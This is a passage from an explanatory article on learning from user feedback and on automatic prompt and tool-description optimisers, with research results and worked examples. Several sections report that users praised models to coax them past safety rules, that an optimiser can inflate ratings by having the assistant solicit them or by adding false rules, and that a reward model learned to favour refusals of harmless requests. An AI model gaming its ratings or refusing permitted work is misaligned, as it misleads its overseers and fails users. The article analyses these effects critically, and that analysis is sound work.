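- pointing out a mistake with a correction ("that's wrong, I asked for Thursday");
- asking for missing information ("what time does it land?").

As the last category shows, "negative" here means only that the answer left something to be done, so a customer who asks for the landing time may be perfectly happy.

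Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations (75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat), whereas earlier annotators had labelled only selected messages. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact category. People can therefore recognise this kind of feedback fairly consistently, but they agree less on its exact category.

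Later in the conversations, more than half of the user messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary traffic, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which the earlier annotators had already found feedback.

Reading every message in a large log by hand is too slow, so Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini with examples to label the messages. The table gives its results as percentages. Precision is the share of messages flagged as feedback that were feedback, and recall is the share of all feedback that the model found.

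| Test | Feedback or not | Positive, negative or none | Exact category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected messages | 81.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 100.0 | 69.2 |
| Every message | 41.6 | 55.4 | 49.0 | 61.1 | 35.9 |

On complete conversations, GPT-4o mini missed almost two thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. Only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. (The 41.6% is lower than the 55.4%, even though merging the positive and negative labels can only make the task easier, so the two figures were probably counted in different ways.) GPT-4o mini is small and newer models have overtaken it, so a developer today could expect better results. It would still be wise to check a detector against a few hundred hand-labelled messages before using its counts to compare prompts.

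In both WildChat and LMSYS, Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic toxicity measure than random requests or requests that led to negative feedback. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it while trying to get it to break its safety rules. Requests that led to praise in LMSYS also scored lower for quality than random ones (0.18 against 0.31), but in WildChat they scored slightly higher (0.33 against 0.31).

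Refusals explained little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

### Learning from complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback could improve a model, this time by changing its weights. GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to requests from the logs, either from the request alone or from the request together with the original answer and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with new answers of each kind. They also tried KTO, which trains a model towards answers that drew praise and away from answers that drew complaints.

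GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat data:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
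| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on short questions but the worst results of the three kinds of new answer on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Training on LMSYS data produced the same pattern, except that Mistral did best on MT-Bench with random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state everything the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Much of the improvement in the table comes from imitating a stronger model, which random requests are enough to achieve.

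The grader may be part of the problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers rewritten with and without the user's feedback. The rewrites without feedback fixed the user's complaint less often, yet an LLM judge preferred them in most settings, including every test on real conversations. Liu and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in LMSYS data. Their automatic scorer preferred the answer written with the complaint in only 19% of pairs when given just the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint.

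A judge may be right to reject a rewrite that fixes the complaint, because the rewrite can still be worse overall. But a judge given only the user's first message cannot take into account what the user explained in the second. The travel company should include the customer's later messages in the judge's input, or it may discard a prompt variant that solved the problem.

### WildReward and the punished refusals

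Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *WILDREWARD* by filtering the feedback more heavily. They built a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score that developers can use in training or to choose between answers. Such models normally learn from pairs of answers that annotators have ranked, but WildReward learned from the messages WildChat users wrote after receiving an answer.

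In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. When Peng and colleagues inspected a smaller sample by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. How often users appear to give feedback depends heavily on the definition of feedback. Liu and colleagues found far more of it in the same source, partly because they counted requests for missing information, while Peng and colleagues required explicit approval or criticism.

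Some of the negative feedback punished the model for behaving correctly. When it refused a harmful request, the user often objected, and a simple pipeline would record the refusal as a bad answer. The travel assistant would face the same problem whenever it declined to give a caller somebody else's booking details. Peng and colleagues filtered the data as follows:

1. They removed conversations that needed images, documents or external tools, along with trivial requests, very long conversations and languages other than English and Chinese.
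2. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the follow-ups into rejection, correction, unclear, positive engagement and satisfaction. Its instructions called for strong evidence.
3. They relabelled an unclear follow-up as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it. This added about 12,310 positive examples. In a check of 20 cases, 90% supported the assumption behind this step.
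4. The model reviewed refusals that had drawn negative feedback, to see whether the request was harmful and the refusal justified. This corrected about 572 labels.
5. They discarded the remaining unclear cases, which left about 186,000 examples.

The instructions in the second step let the labelling model judge the answer itself and mark it as good or bad if the user's follow-up was unclear. Some labels may therefore record a language model's judgement rather than a user's reaction, which weakens the claim to be learning from users.

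The reward model estimates the probability that a user's reaction, on a scale from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction), lies above each of the first three levels. The score is one plus the sum of these probabilities:

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.7. Peng and colleagues compared the larger, 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward with eight conventional reward models of up to 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the best conventional score on each test, in percent.

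| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward came first on two of the seven tests, and at least one conventional model beat it on each of the other five. The two tests it won both measure factual accuracy, and one of them, the hard part of RM-Bench, also checks whether a model prefers a correct answer to a more polished or longer wrong one. This is some evidence that users' reactions don't mainly reflect how charming an answer is.

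The 572 corrected labels were only about 0.3% of the data, but they had a large effect. On test pairs where refusing was right, the smaller version of WildReward preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. However, on pairs where the request was harmless and the model should have helped, the corrections lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. They seem to have made the model favour refusals in general, as well as teaching it when refusal is right.

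Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 after the same training with a conventional reward model. The largest gains were on two tests graded by GPT-4o mini. The experiment did not measure whether users were happier with the trained model, and it did not involve prompts.

### What reactions are good for

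Despite these problems, users' reactions are easy to collect, because the application already stores the conversations and implicit feedback needs no extra effort from users. The sentiment method in *Reading Between the Lines* can be applied to any message that follows an answer, whereas only 0.6% of turns in that study had a rating.

Reactions also come from the people the application is meant to serve, who know things a judge doesn't. The Lisbon customer, for example, knows which day her meeting is. A large and varied group of users helps too. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size and got better models from those with ten times as many different users.

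The most useful part of a reaction is often what the user wrote. "I asked for Thursday and you cancelled my ticket" describes the mistake, and the trace shows which tool cancelled the ticket. With only a thumbs-down, the developer would have to work out what went wrong. An optimiser that rewrites prompts can use the sentence directly, without first reducing it to a positive or negative score.

Weaker signals, such as mouse movements and gaze, may also carry some information about users' preferences. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded both from 59 paid online workers as they read answers, using webcams to track gaze. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The gain is modest, and few travel customers would agree to have their gaze tracked by webcam.

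### A worse prompt with better ratings

Even if every rating is honest, the share of positive ratings can favour the wrong prompt. Suppose the travel company tests two prompts on 1,000 requests each. Customers are satisfied if the assistant resolves their request and dissatisfied if it doesn't. Under prompt A, 1% of satisfied customers and 5% of dissatisfied customers leave a rating. Prompt B resolves fewer requests, but it has the assistant ask for a rating after each success, which raises the share of satisfied customers who leave one to 4%.

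| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 800 | 750 |
| Requests not resolved | 200 | 250 |
| Thumbs-up | 800 × 1% = 8 | 750 × 4% = 30 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 × 5% = 10 | 250 × 5% = 12.5 on average |
| Positive share of ratings | 44% | 71% |

Prompt B fails 50 more customers and looks far better. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down shows why:

thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down = (resolved ÷ unresolved) × (rating rate if satisfied ÷ rating rate if dissatisfied)

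This is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for prompt A and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for prompt B. Prompt B's lower quality reduces the first factor by a quarter, but its request for a rating quadruples the second. As with complaints, more traffic would not correct the ranking.

An optimiser that tries many wordings and keeps the one with the best ratings could arrive at "once the problem is solved, invite the customer to rate the chat" without anyone intending to game the measure. Counting thumbs-down per 1,000 requests would have ranked these two prompts correctly, but only because dissatisfied customers were equally likely to leave a rating under both. A prompt that apologises charmingly could lower the thumbs-down count without resolving any more requests.

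It is better for the application itself to ask a random sample of customers for a rating, in the same words whichever prompt is in use, and to keep the optimiser from editing that request. Some bias will remain, because the customers who answer may differ from those who don't.

### The cost of rare reactions

Rare reactions also make small differences hard to detect. Suppose 0.1% of messages get a thumbs-up and the company wants to know whether a new prompt changes this by 10%, for example to 0.11%. It divides its traffic between the two prompts. The usual formula for the number of messages each prompt needs is

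n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two reaction rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (known as 80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0011, n is about 1.6 million messages for each prompt, or over three million in all. The formula treats messages as independent. Since one customer sends several, the real requirement is probably higher.

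At the Cider Chat users' 0.6% rating rate, detecting a 10% change would take about 273,000 turns per prompt. The 372 users in that study would need more than two and a half years to produce enough turns for both prompts. Detecting a change half as large would take roughly four times as many turns.

Checking outcomes directly takes far less data. If the company checked the bookings database to see whether each customer got the right ticket, it could distinguish an 80% resolution rate from a 75% one with about 1,100 conversations per prompt, by the same formula.

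## How does an optimiser turn failures into a better prompt?

Once the travel company can check each conversation against its bookings database, it can collect failures and reliably score new attempts. In most optimisers, a second language model then repeatedly reads some of the failures and rewrites the prompt. Optimisers differ mainly in what they show the second model and which rewrites they keep.

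### The common loop

1. Choose a parent, the prompt to improve. In the first round this is the prompt already in use.
2. Run the task model with the parent on a batch of training cases, and record the traces and scores.
3. Show the second model the parent and some of the failures, preferably with the correct outcome of each.
4. Ask the second model for a revised prompt.
5. Run the task model with the revision on a set of validation cases.
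6. Keep the revision if it scores better than the parent, and otherwise discard it.
7. Repeat until the budget runs out or the score stops rising, then test the winner once on the held-out set.

Suppose the travel company's system prompt only asks the assistant to help customers manage their bookings. In step 3, the second model receives the Lisbon trace with a note that the customer should have ended up with a Thursday ticket and £40. It might add the rule "If the customer still wants to travel, change the booking and do not refund it." The company then runs the new prompt on date changes and on ordinary refunds. If some date changes still fail, the next round uses those failures to revise the new prompt.

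Step 5 usually requires the most computation. Testing 50 revisions on 100 validation cases requires 5,000 complete conversations, and a multi-step agent may call the model a dozen times in each conversation.

### Designs from before 2025

ProTeGi (2023) has the second model write a critique of the prompt, based on failed examples, and then revise the prompt to address it. ProTeGi compares the critique to a gradient, which gives the direction for adjusting a model's weights during training. TextGrad (2024) extends the comparison to applications with several steps. It turns a critique of the final answer into critiques of the earlier steps and uses those to revise each step's prompt.

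OPRO (2023) gives the second model a list of earlier prompts in order of score and instructs it to write a better one. The list shows which wordings did well, but OPRO uses no critiques, so the model has to infer why.

MIPROv2 (2024) searches for instructions and worked examples together. It drafts several instructions and collects sets of examples from successful runs, which for the travel assistant might include a complete, correct rebooking. It then tests combinations of instructions and examples, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which combination to test next. MIPROv2 is still a common baseline, as in Yuan and Qian's tests of Forge.

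### GEPA and Pareto selection

GEPA (2025, short for Genetic-Pareto) gives the second model the task model's inputs and outputs and the evaluator's comments, and asks it to reflect on what went wrong. By default, GEPA works on three cases at a time. If a revision does better than its parent on those three, GEPA runs it on the full validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. This saves money by avoiding full validation runs for most bad revisions.

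GEPA also has an unusual way of choosing the next parent, because always picking the prompt with the best average score can discard one that has solved a difficult case. Suppose the travel company has scored three prompts on three cases, where 1 is a perfect result.

| Prompt | Date change | Refund | Group booking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confirms every action with the customer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
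| B: explains how changes differ from refunds | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C: the original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), GEPA takes every prompt that has the best score on at least one case, removes those that add nothing to the others, and chooses among the rest at random, in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best. A is best on two cases and B on one, so A becomes the parent two times in three and B one time in three. GEPA never chooses C, which has the same average as B but isn't best on any case. A later rewrite can then start from B and repair its handling of refunds, whereas choosing by average score would always pick A and lose B's perfect handling of date changes.

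The name comes from the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure. GEPA's rule is stricter, since a prompt that comes second on every case can be on the frontier but will not become a parent. Luck also affects which prompts the rule selects, because a language model may solve a case on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

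*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares its prompt optimiser with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that trains a model's weights by sampling several answers to each question and making the better ones more likely. Across four tasks, GEPA scored 10% higher than GRPO on average and up to 20% higher, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the task model. This is probably because GRPO learns only from each run's score, whereas GEPA uses a second model that can read what happened in the run. That model can propose a rule about refunds from a single trace in which a refund cancels a ticket.

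Later tests mostly compare GEPA with other ways of changing a prompt, so they neither confirm nor refute its advantage over reinforcement learning, but they do show that its gains vary. GEPA beat the original prompts on all eight of Yuan and Qian's benchmarks. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites a less favourable study by Giummarra and colleagues, who ran reasoning models on local hardware. In that study, GEPA improved the models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on HotPotQA, and it increased token use.

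Some methods combine prompt rewriting with weight training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates six steps of reinforcement learning with a round of GEPA. *P^2O* (2026), which also combines the two, tested whether a stronger model should write the prompts. On hard development questions, the stronger model's prompts averaged 24.4%, and the task model's own prompts averaged 16.2%. The paper still concludes that better prompts don't guarantee better training, because the weights must also be able to absorb the behaviour the prompts bring out. In one *P^2O* run, GEPA's best score stopped rising at about the eighth iteration.

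### Does a critique work like a gradient?

If critiques worked like gradients, an optimiser would depend on correct training data and would improve steadily with more of it. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Their standard optimiser called the second model three times, first to get a description of how the answer should change, then of how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and finally to get the new prompt. They then altered one part of this procedure at a time.

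| Alteration | Prediction if critiques are gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One call instead of three | Worse prompts | Worse on the logic puzzles, no clear difference elsewhere |
| Wrong answers in the training data | Much worse prompts | No detectable drop |
| No answers in the training data | Worse prompts | Worse on the logic puzzles only |
| Ten passes through the training data | A rising training score, then overfitting | Little change after one pass |

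The first three rows show results when the optimiser accepted every rewrite without testing it. Melcer and colleagues ran each of those versions 30 times, which gave them a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. They did only five runs of each version that tested rewrites before accepting them, so the lack of clear differences in those runs is weak evidence of no effect.

They suggest that wrong answers did little damage because the second model rarely learned anything from a particular question. It mostly added general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to avoid the length limit. Some of this advice doesn't require failures. When they asked the model to improve the prompt without showing it any cases, scores rose on the science questions and the arithmetic. Using failures raised the arithmetic scores more. A developer should therefore compare an optimiser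 with a plain request to improve the prompt before attributing the gain to the failures.

A false instruction can also raise a prompt's score. In one Web of Lies run, the optimiser used feedback from an LLM critic instead of the correct answers. The task model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. The critic replied that all three were telling the truth, although one character's honesty was impossible to determine. The next prompt included the false claim that these puzzles always have definite answers. Accuracy rose because "unknown" is seldom correct and the task model used it too often. Similarly, if nearly all the travel assistant's test cases were date changes, an optimiser could raise its score by forbidding refunds.

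Testing rewrites before accepting them helped mainly by giving the optimiser more rewrites to choose from. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, choosing the best of five rewrites in each round clearly beat accepting every rewrite. Testing a single rewrite and rejecting it if it was worse made no detectable difference.

### Which failures should the second model see?

Many recent optimisers try to show the second model a wider range of failures, for example by clustering all of them and writing a summary. Yang and Shi ran 1,750 optimisations on nine tasks to test whether this helps. The main experiment used seven of these tasks. In five, the optimiser wrote a prompt, for instance for sending support tickets to the right queue or answering customers under a company's policies. In the other two, it wrote a short Python program. GPT-4.1 mini was both the second model and the task model for the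 prompts.

The runs differed in their feedback and in the parent, the text that each round starts from. Some runs used the original text as the parent in every round, while others used the best version so far. The table gives average accuracy on held-out cases, in percent.

| What the second model saw | Starting from the original each time | Building on the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 51.5 | not tested |
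| The first four failures in the list | 63.3 | 94.6 |
| Four dissimilar failures | 69.4 | 94.0 |
| Four random cases, passed or failed | 68.6 | 88.6 |
| A summary of all failures by cluster | 67.1 | 86.4 |
| The same, with the correct answers | 78.9 | 92.8 |

Revising the best version so far, instead of the original, mattered far more than the choice of failures. Revising the best version with four raw failures per round beat revising the original with a full summary by almost 16 points. Once a revision solves a case, that case leaves the list, and four different failures appear in the next round. On the five tasks with the most room for improvement, the four-failure runs eventually showed the second model between 46% and 86% of all the training cases.

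Clustering helped early on. On the same five tasks, in runs that built on the best version, the clustered summary with correct answers was 17 points ahead after the second rewrite, but its lead was gone by the fourth. Clustering would suit the travel company if the company wanted to make one careful edit, but it adds little to a longer search. Forge groups failures for a different purpose, to generate new test cases, so this result doesn't count against it.

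Leaving the correct answers out of the summary lowered accuracy. On the customer-reply task, the first version of the summary usually omitted the criteria for a good reply, and accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 98.1% with four raw failures. Restoring the criteria raised accuracy to 86.9%.

This doesn't contradict the finding that wrong answers do little damage, because the tasks are different. Claude could already work through a science question, so general advice could help it. Yang and Shi withheld information that no model could guess, such as the names of a company's support queues. The travel company's fare rules are also impossible to guess, so its optimiser needs a description of what should have happened in each failed conversation, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide.

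The second model must also copy such facts into the prompt, because the task model doesn't receive the feedback. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. The simple loop, with four failures per round, reached 37.2% accuracy, while GEPA reached 66.4%. By default, GEPA instructs the second model to include task-specific facts. When Yang and Shi added a similar sentence to the simple loop's instructions, its accuracy rose to 85.6% and it used less than half as many tokens as GEPA. The same sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2% on a test of translation errors, where the original prompt already listed every category.

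Even without that sentence, the simple loop matched or beat GEPA on five of the seven prompt tasks in this comparison. GEPA used only 2–15% of its tokens for reflection and the rest for running and checking candidates. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the more capable GPT-4.1 as the second model brought no improvement on the three tasks where this was tested.

The experiment favours the simple loop in some ways. Most of the tasks have hidden rules that an optimiser can collect one after another, the held-out sets contain only 12 to 72 cases, and each search was limited to eight full evaluations. On the two public benchmarks outside the main experiment, the bank questions and the translation errors, building on the best version gained about 9 points, compared with 24 in the main experiment. GEPA's more varied pool may well help in longer searches.

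### Playbooks and their limits

ACE (Agentic Context Engineering, 2025) keeps a playbook, a list of short lessons that the task model reads along with its instructions. After a run, one model call extracts lessons from the trace and another decides which entries to add or change. A model that rewrites a whole prompt may drop useful details, but ACE edits separate entries, so it can add a lesson about luggage without changing an old one about refunds. ACE came second to Forge in Yuan and Qian's tests.

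Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studied a harder setting in which the agent meets each task only once and must apply its lessons to different tasks. This resembles live customer service, where the assistant can't ask a customer to go through the same lost booking again.

Hu first gave the optimiser a memory so that it could learn to write better lessons. Neither of the two versions reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style baseline on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. With a smaller model, the version with a memory produced a much larger playbook and performed worse. Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, and found no consistent improvement over agents that learned nothing. One likely reason is that AppWorld's tasks reuse the same apps, so a lesson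 from one task often applies to the next.

To look for other causes, Hu built an automated workflow to audit 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and in 35 there was also evidence that the agent was at fault. The audit covered only tasks with many failures, so it doesn't show how common such problems are in the whole benchmark. Like the false alarms described earlier, these tasks can lead an optimiser to make the wrong changes.

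GEPA's prompts can grow, as the playbook did. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) optimised a prompt on one set of command-line tasks and then on another, with GPT-5.5 as the second model. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set and 195 after the second, mostly with lessons named after individual tasks. The prompt appeared to contain details copied from the first set, and performance on later tasks got worse. The travel company would have the same problem if its prompt filled up with rules about flights to Lisbon.

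### Designs for production

Benchmarks supply fixed cases and correct answers, but a company has to make its own from live traffic. ALP, the prototype in *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production*, chooses cases to suit the purpose of the session. A debugging session favours recent failures, while a general session samples broadly. A regression session reuses an earlier dataset to check whether later edits have broken something. The cases stay the same until the session ends.

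ALP then builds a tree of versions, each with one edit to its parent. An edit can change the prompt, the tools, the surrounding code or the choice of model. ALP selects parents that no other version beats on both pass rate and cost. This differs from how GEPA uses the Pareto idea. ALP can therefore offer the company a cheap version and a more accurate one. When two edits each help, ALP tries them together in the next round.

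| Benchmark | Original agent | Best version found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.8% at $0.55 per task | 79.0% at $0.24 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 64.0% at $1.31 per task | 80.1% at $0.53 |

LithosAI got these results on benchmarks, not in production. Coding tasks stood in for customers' requests, and deterministic software tests stood in for an LLM judge. LithosAI ran one search on each benchmark. The table is weak evidence for rewriting prompts, because most of the TerminalBench gain came from changes to the surrounding code and tools, and most of the saving came from using a cheaper model for the easier tasks.

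Sony's *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It is for applications in which several agents pass work along, where developers often have a correct final answer but none for the steps in between. A model works backwards from the final answer, drafting the output that the later steps would need from each step, and an LLM judge compares each draft with what the agent produced. PROTEA marks the weak steps on a diagram and suggests a new prompt for whichever one the developer selects. It also rejects suggestions that copy test questions into the prompt.

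Sony tried it on two internal systems. Accuracy at checking business documents rose from 64.3% to 83.9%, on several dozen documents. In a recommendation system, the share of cases with a suitable item among the top five rose from 30% to 38%. In both systems, people wrote and approved the prompt revisions, so the gains came from developers using a good diagnostic tool. Kawamura and colleagues mention no separate held-out set.

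The fully automatic mode improved scores on four of five small workflows, each given deliberately bare prompts and tested on one query. The score for course scheduling rose from 0.186 to 0.800. These results somewhat overstate the optimiser's effect, because they compare the best score over three rounds with the average of three runs without rewriting. The fifth workflow, on word problems, stayed at zero. Its scorer gave almost no credit for a wrong answer, however good the working, so the scores didn't show which revisions were getting closer. The travel company could avoid this by giving partial credit, for instance for finding the right flight before failing to book it.

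OpenAI's tutorial on pharmaceutical summaries, written with the consultancy Bain, uses four graders to decide when to rewrite a prompt. They check the summary of each section for exact chemical names, a length of about 100 words, similarity to the source text, and overall quality as judged by GPT-4.1. A summary passes if three graders approve it or the average score reaches 0.85. Otherwise, a second model rewrites the prompt and the loop tries again, with up to three attempts per section.

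In the printed example, the second model rewrote the prompt five times over five sections. The assistant's task is to summarise, but the final prompt includes an instruction not to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret, synthesize". This probably comes from the developers' fixed instructions, which call for prompts that preserve all explicit information without paraphrasing. Two of the graders also reward text that stays close to the source. It isn't clear that the new prompt is better. It averaged 0.802 over the three sections it was tested on, while the original scored 0.805 on its only section. The loop tests each revision only on the current section and later ones, so the two prompts were never tested on the same set of sections.

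The tutorial also runs GEPA briefly, and the validation score rises from 0.218 to 0.235 on three sections. OpenAI describes this as training on one dataset and validating on another, but the code takes the validation sections from the training data and also leaves them in the training set. The resulting prompt asks for summaries of 45 to 70 words, but the length grader gives full marks only for 80 to 120 words and scores a 60-word summary at 0.8. The example provides working code but no evidence of a real gain.

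### Editing from traces without a test suite

Pydantic's *Your traces already know how to fix your prompt* describes a product that skips offline testing. Pydantic's monitoring service, Logfire, reads up to 100 conversations from the last five days, gives most weight to failures, and proposes a small edit. According to the company, the optimiser must cite specific traces for every claim, and an automatic check rejects proposals without them. The optimiser uses words like "always" and "never" only for patterns that are frequent and well supported. If a failure has a cause outside the prompt, such as a broken tool, the optimiser reports it separately and leaves it out of the prompt. Each edit needs a developer's approval.

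The developer can then try the new prompt on a small share of live traffic (a canary release) and switch back if something goes wrong. Pydantic argues that a single score on a held-out set can hide damage to cases that used to work, but that monitoring the live system will reveal it. Pydantic reports no measured gains, and its own example casts doubt on the claim about monitoring.

In that example, an assistant gets about one legal summary in twenty subtly wrong, and none of these mistakes counts towards the software error rate. The developer sends 10% of traffic to the new prompt, watches for five minutes, sees the error rate hold, then releases the prompt to everyone. If the 40,000 runs in the example cover the three months since anybody last edited the prompt, the assistant writes about 440 summaries a day. The new prompt would then handle about one summary every half hour, so most five-minute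 periods would contain none. By the formula in the previous section, showing that an edit had halved a 5% failure rate would take about 900 summaries under each prompt, or some 20 days of the canary. Somebody would also have to check those summaries against the contracts.

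## How are tool descriptions improved, and how much does it help?

A tool description has a narrower purpose than a system prompt. It should lead the task model to call one tool at the right times and with the right parameters. This makes it easier to test, because a developer can often tell from the customer's message alone which tool the model should call.

### How a model picks a tool

The task model chooses a tool by continuing a text that contains the customer's message and the definition of every available tool, so how well a description works depends on the other descriptions. Two descriptions fitted the Lisbon customer's request about equally well, and the model picked the wrong tool.

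A poor tool description can lead the model to call the wrong tool, call the right tool with the wrong parameters, or fail to call a tool it needs, for instance by telling a customer that Thursday's flights are full without calling search_flights. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) lists wrong tools and wrong parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

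*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) gives an example of a parameter error with a tool that finds the year a scientific work appeared. Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, the model entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, which is not the title of any work. When the description specified the full title, the model entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and got the answer.

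### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the travel company tests its assistant on 150 requests.

| The customer needs | Model calls change_booking | Model calls refund_booking |
|---|---|---|
| A change (100 requests) | 80 | 20 |
| A refund (50 requests) | 10 | 40 |

For refund_booking, the 40 correct calls are true positives (TP). The 20 unwanted refunds are false positives (FP), and the 10 refunds that the model missed are false negatives (FN). Three measures summarise these counts:

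precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 60 = 67%

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / 110 = 73%

Precision is the share of calls to the tool that were right, and recall is the share of requests needing the tool for which the model called it. F1 combines them and is low if either is low. If the model called refund_booking for all 150 requests, recall would be 100%, but precision would be 33% and F1 would be 50%.

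F1 gives unwanted and missed refunds equal weight, which may not suit the company. The Lisbon customer lost her seat because of an unwanted refund, while a missed refund may only mean that the customer has to ask again. F1 for tool choice also doesn't measure the parameters, so a change to the wrong date counts as correct.

These measures need a label for the correct tool, but the label doesn't have to come from users. Staff can read "move me to Thursday" and record change_booking as the correct tool, whatever feedback the customer gave. A language model can do much of this labelling. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the correct tool for each step of their test requests, then checked 100 labels by hand and found 96 correct. Anthropic suggests optionally recording the expected tools in each test case, but warns against being too strict, since a task may have several valid solutions.

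### Microsoft's nine skills

Microsoft has tested automatic rewriting on a product in use, an assistant for company group chats (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Rewrite Suffices*). A language model called the planner passes each message to one or more of nine skills, such as email, web search or calendar scheduling. A skill may do more than a single tool, but the planner also chooses it from a written description. If two descriptions overlap, the planner may send a question about somebody's manager to the general people search instead of the skill that looks up managers.

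Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model drafts a description from the skill's name.
2. The planner handles a set of labelled training queries, and the program records the false positives, false negatives and correct calls.
3. The language model receives the description, up to five errors of each kind and an equal number of correct calls. It looks for patterns in the errors and revises the description.
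4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to ten rounds, or until F1 on the training queries passes 90%. It keeps the description with the highest training F1.

A simpler version gives the language model all the errors at once and stops after one rewrite.

For the final test, product and engineering experts wrote 372 synthetic queries and labelled them with the right skills. The assistant's F1 was 79.4% with the existing, manually tuned descriptions. Zhou and colleagues then replaced one description at a time with an automatic one, leaving the other eight unchanged. Each figure in the table is the F1 of the whole assistant, in percent.

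| Skill with the automatic description | First draft | One rewrite | Up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge | 77.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| People search | 79.2 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Email | 78.6 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| Manager lookup | 79.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Work-back plan | 78.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Direct reports | 79.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Web search | 78.4 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| Calendar | 77.6 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
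| Status report | 77.6 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Average | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

The average of 79.2% is practically the same as the manual baseline's 79.4%. Zhou and colleagues ran the procedure three times, and the standard deviation for each skill averaged 0.78 points, so a gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance. But they ran the manual baseline only once, and a lucky or unlucky run would have shifted all nine comparisons in the same direction.

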